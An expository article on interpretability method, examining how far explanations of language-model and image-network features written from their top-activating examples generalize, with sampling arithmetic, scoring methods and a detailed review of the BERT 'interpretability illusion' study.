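# Probe inputs as a sample: how far explanations built from a feature's top examples generalize

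## How a feature is explained from its top examples

A neural network computes with long lists of numbers. A language model, for example, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a series of layers that each change them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. In one of the most common methods, they pick a single number, find the inputs on which it is largest, and write a short phrase describing what those inputs have in common. Papers and public databases then present the phrase as the number's meaning.

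The method takes little compute and works on almost any network, and its results often look convincing. But a researcher usually looks at only ten or twenty inputs, out of the many thousands that were run through the network to find them and the practically unlimited number that could have been.

### Neurons, directions and SAE features

The simplest thing to explain is a neuron: one fixed position in a layer's list. Suppose a layer had only three neurons and held the values (2, −1, 3) at some token. The activation of the third neuron at that token is then 3. (Usage varies. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), writing for newcomers, call the whole output of a layer an activation. In work on single features the word means one number.)

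A direction is a weighted mix of neurons. If three neurons have activations 2, −1 and 3, the activation along the direction with weights (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. A single neuron is a direction with all its weight on one neuron. Researchers became interested in other directions because most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they activate in largely unrelated contexts.

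Nobody knows in advance which directions are worth examining, so a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns a large set of them from the activity of one layer. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where $x$ is the layer's list of numbers and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. A decoder then approximates the original list as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeping most of $f$ at zero, so that typically fewer than 1% of its entries are active on any input. Each entry of $f$ is an SAE feature. If the direction above belonged to an SAE and had an offset of −2 (its entry in $b_{enc}$), its activation would be 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, and it would be zero at any token where the weighted sum was below 2.

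SAEs commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. One feature might activate on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve". Neurons, directions and SAE features all have one activation per token, so "feature" can refer to any of them.

Google DeepMind (2024) illustrated its own SAEs with a feature that seems to respond to idioms, including "hit the nail on the head". With made-up numbers, its record for one short sentence could look like this:

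| Token | They | hit | the | nail | on | the | head | again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

### The procedure

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used a set-up close to common practice, and it makes a good running case.

1. Pick a feature. They drew features at random from an SAE for Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and kept those that rose above a minimum activation somewhere in the data.
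2. Run a probe set through the model, that is, a finite collection of inputs, and record the feature's activations. Their main probe set held 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each. The passages came from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text on which the SAE had also trained.
3. Sort the passages by how strongly the feature activates on them and keep the top examples. They kept ten, which they describe as the standard number.
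4. Show the top examples to an explainer, with the activating tokens highlighted. Their explainer was Gemini Flash, a Google language model, with instructions to describe the common pattern in one or two sentences and to admit it if there was no clear one.
5. Hand the explanation to a scorer, usually another language model. The scorer has to judge from the explanation where the feature activates, and the researcher compares its answers with the recorded activations.

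A person can act as the explainer, and in the early work a person always did. But Kim and colleagues note that manual inspection typically stops at around a hundred features, which is why researchers turned to language models.

The number of tokens and examples varies between pipelines. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran ten million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a web corpus, through their models and showed the explainer 40 examples per feature. They also drew examples from lower in the ranking, because explanations written from top examples alone described those examples well but missed much of the rest.

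The probe set also determines which features can be explained. In one SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never activated on their ten million tokens. On the Pile, which was closer to that SAE's training data, the share dropped to 1%. Other features activate, but too rarely to fill a set of top examples. Of the 258 Pythia features that activated at least once in van der Ben and colleagues' Pile sample, only 143 had ten activating passages. For the rest, the top examples included every passage that activated the feature.

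### Four scores

An explanation is only a guess until somebody checks it against activations, and four checks are in wide use.

Simulation is the oldest. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual values. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out for tokens pooled across all the test passages. With $a_t$ for the actual activation at token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages, it is

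$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

If the scorer predicts 4 for "hit", "nail" and "head" in the idiom sentence and 0 for everything else, the formula gives 16/√(34 × 30), or about 0.50. The scorer correctly predicted activity at "nail" and "head", wrongly predicted it at "hit", and missed the weak activity on the small words in between. A perfect prediction would score 1, and guessing would average about 0.

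In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts which ones activate the feature, instead of working token by token. Van der Ben and colleagues report the result as an AUC, the probability that a random activating passage is rated higher than a random non-activating one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

Fuzzing again tests the explanation on single tokens. The scorer reads passages in which some tokens are marked, correctly in some passages and wrongly in others, and judges which markings fit the explanation. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced both fuzzing and detection, point out that an explanation that names the right words but not the right contexts may do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

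*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines a score called purity. A language model rates natural passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the described concept, and the researcher discards the 1s. The researcher then ranks the remaining passages by activation, strongest first, and purity is the average precision of that ranking. It is high if passages with the concept come first. If only the first, second and fourth passages had the concept, precision at those three would be 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity would be their mean, 0.92. Low purity means that the feature also activates strongly on unrelated text.

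All four scores depend on which test passages are used. For detection, van der Ben and colleagues used the ten top-activating passages as positives and ten random passages as negatives. Simulation usually runs on a "top-and-random" mix. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that this oversamples strong activations and introduces bias, which people accept because scoring hundreds of passages per feature would cost too much. A good score on such a set is mostly evidence that the explanation fits the feature's strong activations. The scores also vary considerably with the corpus and the examples drawn from it.

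### From image networks to public browsers

The practice began with image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained one on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet. For a random subset of its feature maps (a feature map is one filter applied across the whole image), they displayed the image patches that produced the nine strongest activations in a separate validation set. Beside each patch they put a reconstruction of the parts that had driven the response. Many maps looked easy to name, such as those for dog faces or keyboards. For one map, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, and only the reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background. Someone naming that map from the patches alone could easily have picked a foreground object.

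In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used labeled images to identify what each unit detects, instead of relying on people to inspect its top examples. They assembled a set of images called Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly down to the pixel. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. They then measured the overlap between the regions above that level and each labeled concept, using intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area). A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its score passed 0.04. In the highest layer they tested, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written.

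Bau and colleagues wrote that their method "works only as well as the underlying data set", since a unit that responds to something Broden lacks will look uninterpretable. Their method also labeled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels can fit the same handful of street scenes, but only "horizontal lines" implies that the unit would also respond to a photograph of window blinds.

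Researchers later applied this approach to text. Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, surveys work on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and describes studies in which researchers retrieved the texts that most activated a unit and had people look for patterns in them. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues fully automated the process in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. They recorded activations on about 60,000 passages of 64 tokens, gave GPT-4 the top five passages for each neuron, and then had a model simulate the activations from the explanation. They published explanations for 300,000 neurons, the largest effort of its kind at the time according to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations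 of Neurons* (2023), an early audit of the results.

SAEs further increased the number of features to explain, and cheaper open models made explaining them affordable. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, estimated that explaining 1.5 million SAE features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Most people now look up features in an online feature browser. The main one is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin founded in 2023. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, released its code and four terabytes of data. By late 2026 users could search some 50 million features and other vectors on the site, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists a further 8.6 million neurons from ten models. A typical page shows a feature's top activations, a chart of how often it is active, and a one-line explanation. For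 many features, the site's operators generated the explanation with Neuronpedia's standard method, which is to give the top activations to a GPT model. One Neuronpedia explainer uses the 24 tokens around each maximum and the ten output tokens that the feature most promotes. The stored fuzzing tests that Chen examined used twenty activating 17-token windows per feature and only five non-activating ones.

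The text behind those top activations varies from release to release. A dashboard for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses 36,864 passages of 128 tokens (about 4.7 million tokens) from the Pile, according to its Neuronpedia page. For Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists 24,576 passages of the same length (about 3.1 million tokens) from SlimPajama, another general corpus. For an SAE from Gemma Scope 2 on a chat-tuned Gemma 3 model, it lists 238,145 passages of 512 tokens (about 122 million tokens) from two collections of chatbot conversations. Someone who compares an "idiom" feature across the three is therefore comparing different corpora as well as different models.

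### From ten inputs to all inputs

One Gemma 2 feature on Neuronpedia has the explanation "references to datasets and training methodologies in deep learning". This is worded as a general definition, without limiting it to the Pile or to the passages that happened to rank highest.

A feature's top examples in a particular probe set give the explainer direct evidence that those examples share some property. Readers take the explanation to mean something broader, that the feature activates on inputs with that property and not on others across the target population (all the inputs for which the explanation is supposed to hold).

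The narrow claim can be true while the broad one fails, and Puri and colleagues give an example of each way this can happen. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". That description fit the natural passages well, and purity was high, but it was too loose to guide someone writing new sentences to activate the feature. Another feature responded strongly to the word "each" and also to many unrelated words that its description left out. The pattern in the top examples can even depend on the source of the text. Vijayakumar's survey includes work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who repeated the exercise for the same neurons of the language model BERT on several datasets and called what they found an "interpretability illusion".

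Neuronpedia's launch post, *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, says that maximum activating examples "can be misleading", and the site lets visitors test a feature on their own text. This helps with one feature at a time, but it doesn't establish when a statement about ten inputs can be generalized to all inputs. A pollster can generalize from a thousand interviews to a country because the thousand people were chosen at random. Top examples are chosen by ranking, so generalizing from them to the target population needs a different justification.

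## What the top examples are a sample of

Suppose a researcher looks at the ten top examples of the idiom feature, finds an idiom in each, and writes "activates on idioms". To get from those ten passages to the whole target population, the researcher needs four premises:

1. The probe set represents the target population. Otherwise the feature might also activate on something the probe set lacks, such as song lyrics.
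2. The top examples represent the feature's whole range of activation. Otherwise the passages with moderate activations might contain no idioms.
3. The pattern in the top examples is what the feature responds to. Otherwise the idioms might only accompany the real trigger, such as a chatty tone.
4. Inputs with the pattern activate the feature. Otherwise it might activate on a few idioms and ignore the rest.

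Researchers seldom write these down. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the field still has no general logic for getting from results to claims about mechanisms. They put measurement before everything else: whatever a researcher infers, some of it depends on how they measured. With top examples, measuring means picking a probe set and sorting it. (Hu and colleagues also separate the information a network contains from the information it uses. Even if all four premises are true, the model might not use its idiom feature for anything.)

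### Four ways to be wrong

Researchers can test how much a label depends on the probe set by running Network Dissection, the labeling method of Bau and colleagues, on different photographs. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares the labels that 123 strongly activating neurons received from two photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The labels were very different for 69 of them. Only 7 of those 69 scored above 0.04, the usual pass mark, for both labels, so most of them probably don't detect two things that each happened to be common in one collection. For most of the 69, a researcher who had started with the other collection would have published a different label and could not have discovered the problem from their own photographs.

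A good probe set doesn't help if a feature's strongest activations are unlike the rest. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's top examples are about nuclear weapons, while its lower activations seem to be about international conflict more broadly. Another feature's top examples are about the Space Shuttle, but it also activates more weakly on "enterprise" in a passage about the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a shuttle. Labels that fit the top examples, "nuclear weapons" and "the Space Shuttle", therefore describe these features poorly. Relying on top examples can also hide things people care about, such as bias. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), a model's known bias shows up in the mid-range examples but not in the maximal ones.

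Problems with the shared pattern are harder to spot. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) raises the question of whether a neuron that activates on photographs of planes is recognizing planes or planes in the sky. If every plane in the target population is in the sky, the two explanations make identical predictions, and more samples from that population can't distinguish them. Choosing the wrong explanation matters only when someone applies it to photographs of planes in hangars, or makes a claim about what the neuron detects.

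In real data the properties usually overlap only partly, so picking the wrong one causes errors. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, describe a bird feature whose top images show pale tail feathers, but also prominent tails, particular tail poses and birds in flight. When they turned the feature up inside the network and converted the result back into an image, the tail brightened toward white. They also measured how informative top examples are. They showed a language model two photographs that the network represents similarly but that differ strongly in the feature's activation, and asked which one activated it more. On one set of bird features, the model was right 66% of the time when given top images, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding images with low activations raised this to 73%, and adding the edited images raised it to 75%. Most of the improvement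 came from the low-activation images, which show what the feature doesn't respond to, information that top examples can't provide.

An explanation can fit everything that activates a feature and still describe inputs that don't activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 activating passages per feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. Among 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Bad imitations don't seem to be the reason. Human raters found 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real activating examples, compared with 83% of actual activating examples.

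That is about 6% of well-scoring features. But Tian and colleagues had already dropped most of the 10,000 features they sampled, because the features were too rare or didn't activate on shortened versions of their own examples. Nobody knows the rate among those. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a feature described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" had very low activations on all the coffee-related words in the test, including the ten that should have suited it best.

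### Drawing the probe set

To get ten top examples, a researcher first selects a probe set from some population, then ranks it and keeps the extremes. If the first selection is random, elementary probability gives its limits.

Suppose a feature activates in a certain context, and the context turns up in a share $p$ of the inputs in the population. The probability that it is missing from a random probe set of $N$ inputs is

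$$(1-p)^N$$

A context that occurs once in 10,000 passages has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000, the size van der Ben and colleagues used for each corpus. With the 36,864 passages behind the Gemma Scope dashboard, the chance is 2.5%. Being 95% sure of catching a context at least once takes about $3/p$ passages, where $p$ is the fraction of passages that contain it. A single passage usually isn't enough to affect an explanation.

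These figures are optimistic because they treat passages as independent. Suppose the 10,000 passages are ten each from 1,000 documents, and the context fills one document in a thousand from start to finish. It then makes up 0.1% of passages, and if the passages were independent, it would be missing from only about one probe set in 22,000. But passages from the same document either all have the context or all lack it, so only the number of documents matters, and the chance of missing the context is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37% again. Many contexts, such as the legal language of a contract, tend to last through a whole document.

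Next, suppose that a researcher draws ten activating inputs at random, without ranking them, and all ten contain an idiom. How common could exceptions still be? If a share $q$ of activating inputs lack an idiom, ten random ones all have one with probability $(1-q)^{10}$. This drops to 5% at

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

If ten examples all fit an explanation, the exception rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With a hundred examples the limit falls to 3%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

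Even this assumes that the researcher had idioms in mind before looking at the examples. Normally the explainer gets the examples first and then finds something they have in common, which is much easier. If it chooses from 1,000 possible patterns, the researcher has to replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/1,000 to be 95% sure that none of them fits ten examples by luck, and the limit rises to 63% exceptions. Nobody knows what number should replace 1,000 for an explainer that can write any sentence.

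Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. It limits the gap between an explanation's score on the probe set and its score in the population, on two conditions: the inputs are independent random draws from the population, and the explanation comes from a finite list $C$. If the score is plain accuracy, then with probability $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

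$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every explanation on the list at once, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidate explanations and $\delta$ = 0.05, that is 0.023. For precision, the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation, $n$ counts only the activating inputs. If the feature activates on 100 of the 10,000, the margin grows to 0.23. With ten it is 0.73, which is nearly useless for a score between 0 and 1.

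Yan and colleagues write that most existing methods meet both conditions. This seems generous for the random-draw condition. ImageNet is a random draw from whatever process produced it, but that may not be the population people want to know about. They also propose resampling the probe set with replacement 100 times to see how often the explanation changes. This is a good way to find explanations that depend on a few inputs, but any context missing from the original probe set will also be missing from all 100 resamples.

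### Ranking it

These calculations don't apply to a feature's ten top examples, because the researcher picked those examples for being extreme. A hypothetical feature shows how much this selection matters. In some probe set, it has 1,000 activations in context A, with a mean of 5, and 10,000 in context B, with a mean of 4. The activations in each context are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Context B supplies 91% of the activations.

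The tenth-highest of 1,000 values is near the 99th percentile, which for A is 5 + 2.33 × 0.5, or about 6.16. A B activation must be 4.33 standard deviations above B's mean to reach that level. This happens about 7.6 times in a million, so the expected number among 10,000 B activations is 0.08. The top ten will almost always all come from A.

| Examples | Expected from A | Expected from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
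| Top 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Top 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Top 1,000 | 599 | 401 |
| All 11,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 at random | 0.9 | 9.1 |

An explainer given the top ten examples will describe A well. Adding more top examples helps slowly, because even the top thousand contain more A than B. Ten random examples would mostly show B, but there is a 39% chance that they would include no A. Stratified sampling, which draws examples from several levels of activation, is one compromise.

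Small differences far out in the tails determine which examples the explainer sees, so the context with the higher average doesn't always supply most of them. If B's standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5, the cutoff for the top ten would be about 7.09, and almost all ten would come from B.

If the probe set is a random draw and no two activations tie, the top ten are a random sample of all the inputs in the population whose activation is higher than the eleventh's. This is because the eleventh value gives no information about the other ten except that they are higher. For a probe set of 10,000 passages, those inputs are roughly the top 0.1% of the population. The 26% limit applies to them, at least for a pattern the researcher had in mind beforehand, so ten agreeing top examples are decent evidence about the top 0.1% but no evidence about the rest.

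A larger probe set is less likely to lack a context altogether, but its top ten examples come from a narrower slice of it. With ten million passages, they are the top 0.0001%. In the example, a probe set 100 times as large would raise the tenth-highest A value to 6.86, and the expected number of B activations above it would fall from 0.08 to 0.005.

No mathematical guarantee can connect the top of a unit's activation range to the rest without assumptions about the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) proves impossibility results for explaining a unit from artificial images that maximize its activation, and the argument extends to the natural images that activate it most. Someone could also deliberately build a network in which a unit's top images have nothing to do with what it usually responds to.

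The best defense of top examples is that strong activations are the ones that matter. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for their SAEs of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. For each of four features, they took about 1,000 activations of all strengths and had a language model rate how well the text fit the explanation. Text that activated a feature strongly fit very well, and the fit got worse as activations weakened. Nearly all the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues weren't too worried about this, because they expected very weak activations to mean little and argued that the largest ones affect the model's behavior most.

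That may well be right for activations near zero, but B's activations in the example aren't weak. They average 4, against 5 for A, and there are ten times as many of them, so B accounts for 89% of the feature's total activation. The defense works if a feature's moderate activations are negligible or similar to its strongest ones, and a researcher has to look at some of them to find out. Templeton and colleagues did this for four features, which they had picked because the interpretations were straightforward.

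### Which population?

The explanation "activates on context A" is wrong for 91% of the invented feature's activations in the population above. In a population without context B, it would be right for all of them, even though the feature and its top ten examples would be the same. Whether the explanation is right therefore depends on the target population, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik would have called the ecology. Researchers could reasonably mean at least three things by "target population".

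One population the top examples could be a sample of is the training data, such as the Pile for van der Ben and colleagues' SAE. For an open model, this is the easiest population to sample properly. The sample supports only the modest claim that the feature activates on idioms in text like the training data. Outsiders can't sample the training data of most commercial models, so they have to use a public substitute.

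Another is deployment traffic, meaning whatever people and programs send to the model. It's the natural choice for anyone who wants to use a feature to flag problems, but it is hard to obtain, and last year's sample may not represent this year's traffic. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows how much switching datasets can change an explanation. The researchers trained an SAE on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data and interpreted its features on two public datasets, one of web text and one of chatbot conversations. On web text, one feature activated most on sarcasm in reported speech, another on sarcastic quotes from fictional characters, and a third on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. On the conversations, all three activated most on instructions to behave like a sarcastic assistant.

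Neither set of descriptions is a mistake. The researchers settled on "sarcastic persona", which covers both, but they would have struggled to reach that label from web text alone. Van der Ben and colleagues similarly note that a feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and on the Pile may be specific to one domain rather than unreliably measured.

The broadest population to choose is all possible strings. An unqualified explanation sounds like a claim about all of them, and a researcher would need such a claim to rule out surprises from a hostile user. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{150}$ strings of 32 tokens, nearly all gibberish. There is no natural way to weight them, so "at most 26% exceptions" is meaningless. The only claim left is that no string without an idiom activates the feature strongly, which a sample can refute with one counterexample but can't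 prove.

Researchers can still search for counterexamples. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, wrote an algorithm that changes a prompt to raise a neuron's activation while keeping the text fluent, to explore prompts somewhat outside the usual distribution. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write such texts directly. They gave it eight attempts at each of 512 SAE features. For 31% of the features, its best text produced a higher activation than anything in a corpus of ten million tokens, so the corpus maximum was not the real maximum. The same may be true of other features, since the search isn't exhaustive. For 11% of features, the eight attempts typically didn't activate the feature at all.

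The generated texts were stronger examples than the corpus passages, but they gave worse explanations. With explanations written from generated texts, the scorer recognized 38% of the activating passages in a held-out set, compared with 71% for explanations written from corpus passages. The explanations from generated texts were specific but too narrow. This roughly fits the slice argument, since the top of a larger population is even less typical of the whole. But it isn't a clean test, because the held-out passages came from a corpus, which favors explanations written from a corpus, and the generated texts were less varied. De Schamphelaere and colleagues blame the lack of variety, because they rewarded their model only for strength, but choosing more varied texts from its output didn't close the gap.

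### Other inputs and other models

All of this concerns one model, but researchers often want to say that language models in general have idiom features. That claim generalizes to a different population. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as a sampling problem too. The unit is a model instance, meaning one architecture, one set of initial parameters and one training dataset. A researcher who finds a mechanism in GPT-2 has a sample of one, and usually can't say which population it represents. The models available for study also aren't a representative sample of possible models, since companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

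It's clear what counts as the same feature when only the inputs change, but not when the model changes too. There is no reason to expect the fifth neuron in a layer to do the same job after the model is retrained from different random values. Trott lists five ways parts of two models might correspond: they might perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights.

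Trott tried two of these on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some heads mostly attend to the token just before the current one. Trott looked for these heads in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. They appeared at about the same time in every run, after roughly two billion tokens of training. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in the strength of the strongest such head. The heads' positions were much less consistent, even between runs of the same model.

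The evidence about models is fairly strong because it covers 36 training runs, though all are from one family. The heads behaved very similarly across the ten inputs, which were English stories of about 1,000 words each. But adding more training runs couldn't show whether the heads do the same on computer code, nor could adding more stories show whether a different family of models has them. Trott mentions in a footnote that prompts could be a further source of variation, which would make the right comparison group even harder to identify.

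For SAE features, the two problems are connected. Van der Ben and colleagues cite work showing that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points learn different features, so a feature may have no exact counterpart even in a second SAE for the same model. In practice, researchers who want to match features across models often have little to compare except the features' explanations. If "activates on idioms" is true only of the top 0.1% of inputs in each model, two features can share that explanation and respond differently to nearly all other inputs.

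## The interpretability illusion found in BERT

The simplest way to find out whether an explanation depends on the probe set is to keep the model and the feature the same, change the text, and read the top examples again. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* and found that one neuron could appear to have several unrelated meanings. BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns text into lists of numbers for other programs to use and doesn't write replies. The study is small and BERT is old, but they also tested several possible causes of this result and ran the same procedure on random directions, a control that researchers have since applied to SAEs.

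### Three meanings for one neuron

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" first looked at neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, using 164,246 questions from Quora. One of the questions that activated it most was "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" Others asked the same about songs by Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Anyone who saw only these examples would probably have labeled the neuron "questions about the meaning of songs".

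Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples included sentences about a football club's talks over a new stadium in 2006, a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940, and the band Queen changing record labels in 2010. All three began with a date, so "historical events" would have been a reasonable label. In a sample from online novels, the top examples described characters taking things out of pockets and bags, as in "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat and spoke into the receiver."

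Each label fits the sentences it came from, and a researcher who looked at only one corpus would have seen no sign of the other two labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion.

### The annotation experiment

To see how common the illusion was, they used four corpora with 624,712 sentences in total: the Quora questions, the novels, and two separate sets of Wikipedia sentences. BERT places a special marker before every sentence, and researchers often use its final-layer output at that marker, a list of 768 numbers, to summarize the sentence. Each neuron in the study is one of those numbers. A random direction combines all 768 with random weights.

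Annotators then read sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or sentences picked at random. Two annotators read each set and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
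| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

The patterns in top examples were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences. Even so, they missed about three of the ten sentences on average.

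*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no confidence intervals. Treating the sets as independent gives 95% intervals of roughly 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. So top examples clearly contain more patterns than random sentences do. The comparison between neurons and random directions is much less precise, since the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points either way.

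A shared pattern was about six times as common in a neuron's top examples as in random sentences, so finding one is good evidence that the sentences aren't a random sample. But patterns were just as common in the top examples of random directions, so a researcher who finds one learns almost nothing about whether the direction is special to the model.

The most direct evidence on generalizing is the number of distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, which averaged 2.5. A neuron with one consistent meaning would score 1. The average is less certain than it looks, because Bolukbasi and colleagues counted the patterns by hand, and two annotators could describe the same ten sentences differently. The count also had no baseline, and even two top-ten lists from different halves of Quora might suggest different labels. The sample is small too. The paper's text refers to 25 neurons, but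 the results table has 25 *sets* spread over the four corpora. Only five of those sets come from Quora, so at most five neurons in the table can have a set from every corpus.

### Why the pattern changes with the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes of the illusion: the corpora differ greatly, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

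A linear classifier trained to tell which corpus a sentence came from, using only the 768 numbers that represent the sentence in BERT, was highly accurate, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's space. The sentences farthest along a given direction in one corpus are therefore in a different region from those in another, and there is no reason for the two sets to resemble each other.

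They also compared the top examples' activations. Across all neurons and pairs of corpora, the activation ranges of the two top tens overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. Two conflicting labels may then both be partly right, one about strong activations and the other about moderate ones, as with contexts A and B in the invented feature above. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) accordingly attributes the illusion partly to looking only at highly activating inputs and partly to the choice of dataset. Looking only at highly activating inputs does not explain the overlapping cases as easily, because sentences from both corpora had similar activations in those cases.

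The 62% figure also means that merging corpora does not fully solve the problem. If a researcher pooled two corpora whose ranges don't overlap, the new top ten would all come from one of them, and the pattern in the other would be missed. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the illusion may not affect the neurons it studies, partly because they promote one particular next token and partly because the probe set was the Pile, which mixes many datasets. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two of those datasets. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

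Different regions explain why the patterns change, but not why there are patterns at all. Here the proposed cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to include some neighbors. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues took each top example and measured its similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the corpus. They also measured the similarities among the top examples themselves. If the top examples are simply a clump of neighbors, the two histograms should look alike. Their locality score is intersection over union, the measure that Network Dissection uses for image regions, applied to the two histograms:

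$$L = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the heights of the two histograms at bar $i$. Histograms with bars of (0, 4, 6) and (5, 4, 1), for example, score (0 + 4 + 1)/(5 + 4 + 6) = 0.33, and identical histograms score 1.

The average score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). The first group averaged higher in every corpus, though the difference was significant at the 5% level only for Quora and the novels. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that the patterns come primarily from local similarity, which seems too strong. The score depends on the width of the histogram bars, so it is useful mainly for comparing the two groups, and that comparison can't show what share of the patterns local similarity accounts for.

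Different neurons share top examples more than chance would predict, which matters for anyone who reads top examples one feature at a time. The 768 neurons' top tens for Quora have 7,680 places in total. Choosing each neuron's ten questions at random would fill those places with about 7,500 different questions, but there were only 4,551. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons, and the 1% of questions furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places.

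The three questions that appeared most often were about a lyric, a song and a television show, all with titles or phrases in quotation marks. They look a lot like the top examples of neuron 221. The neuron's apparent response to song titles may therefore have more to do with which Quora questions are unusual than with the neuron itself. Unusual sentences don't fully explain the illusion, however, because it persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1%, and then 10%, of questions.

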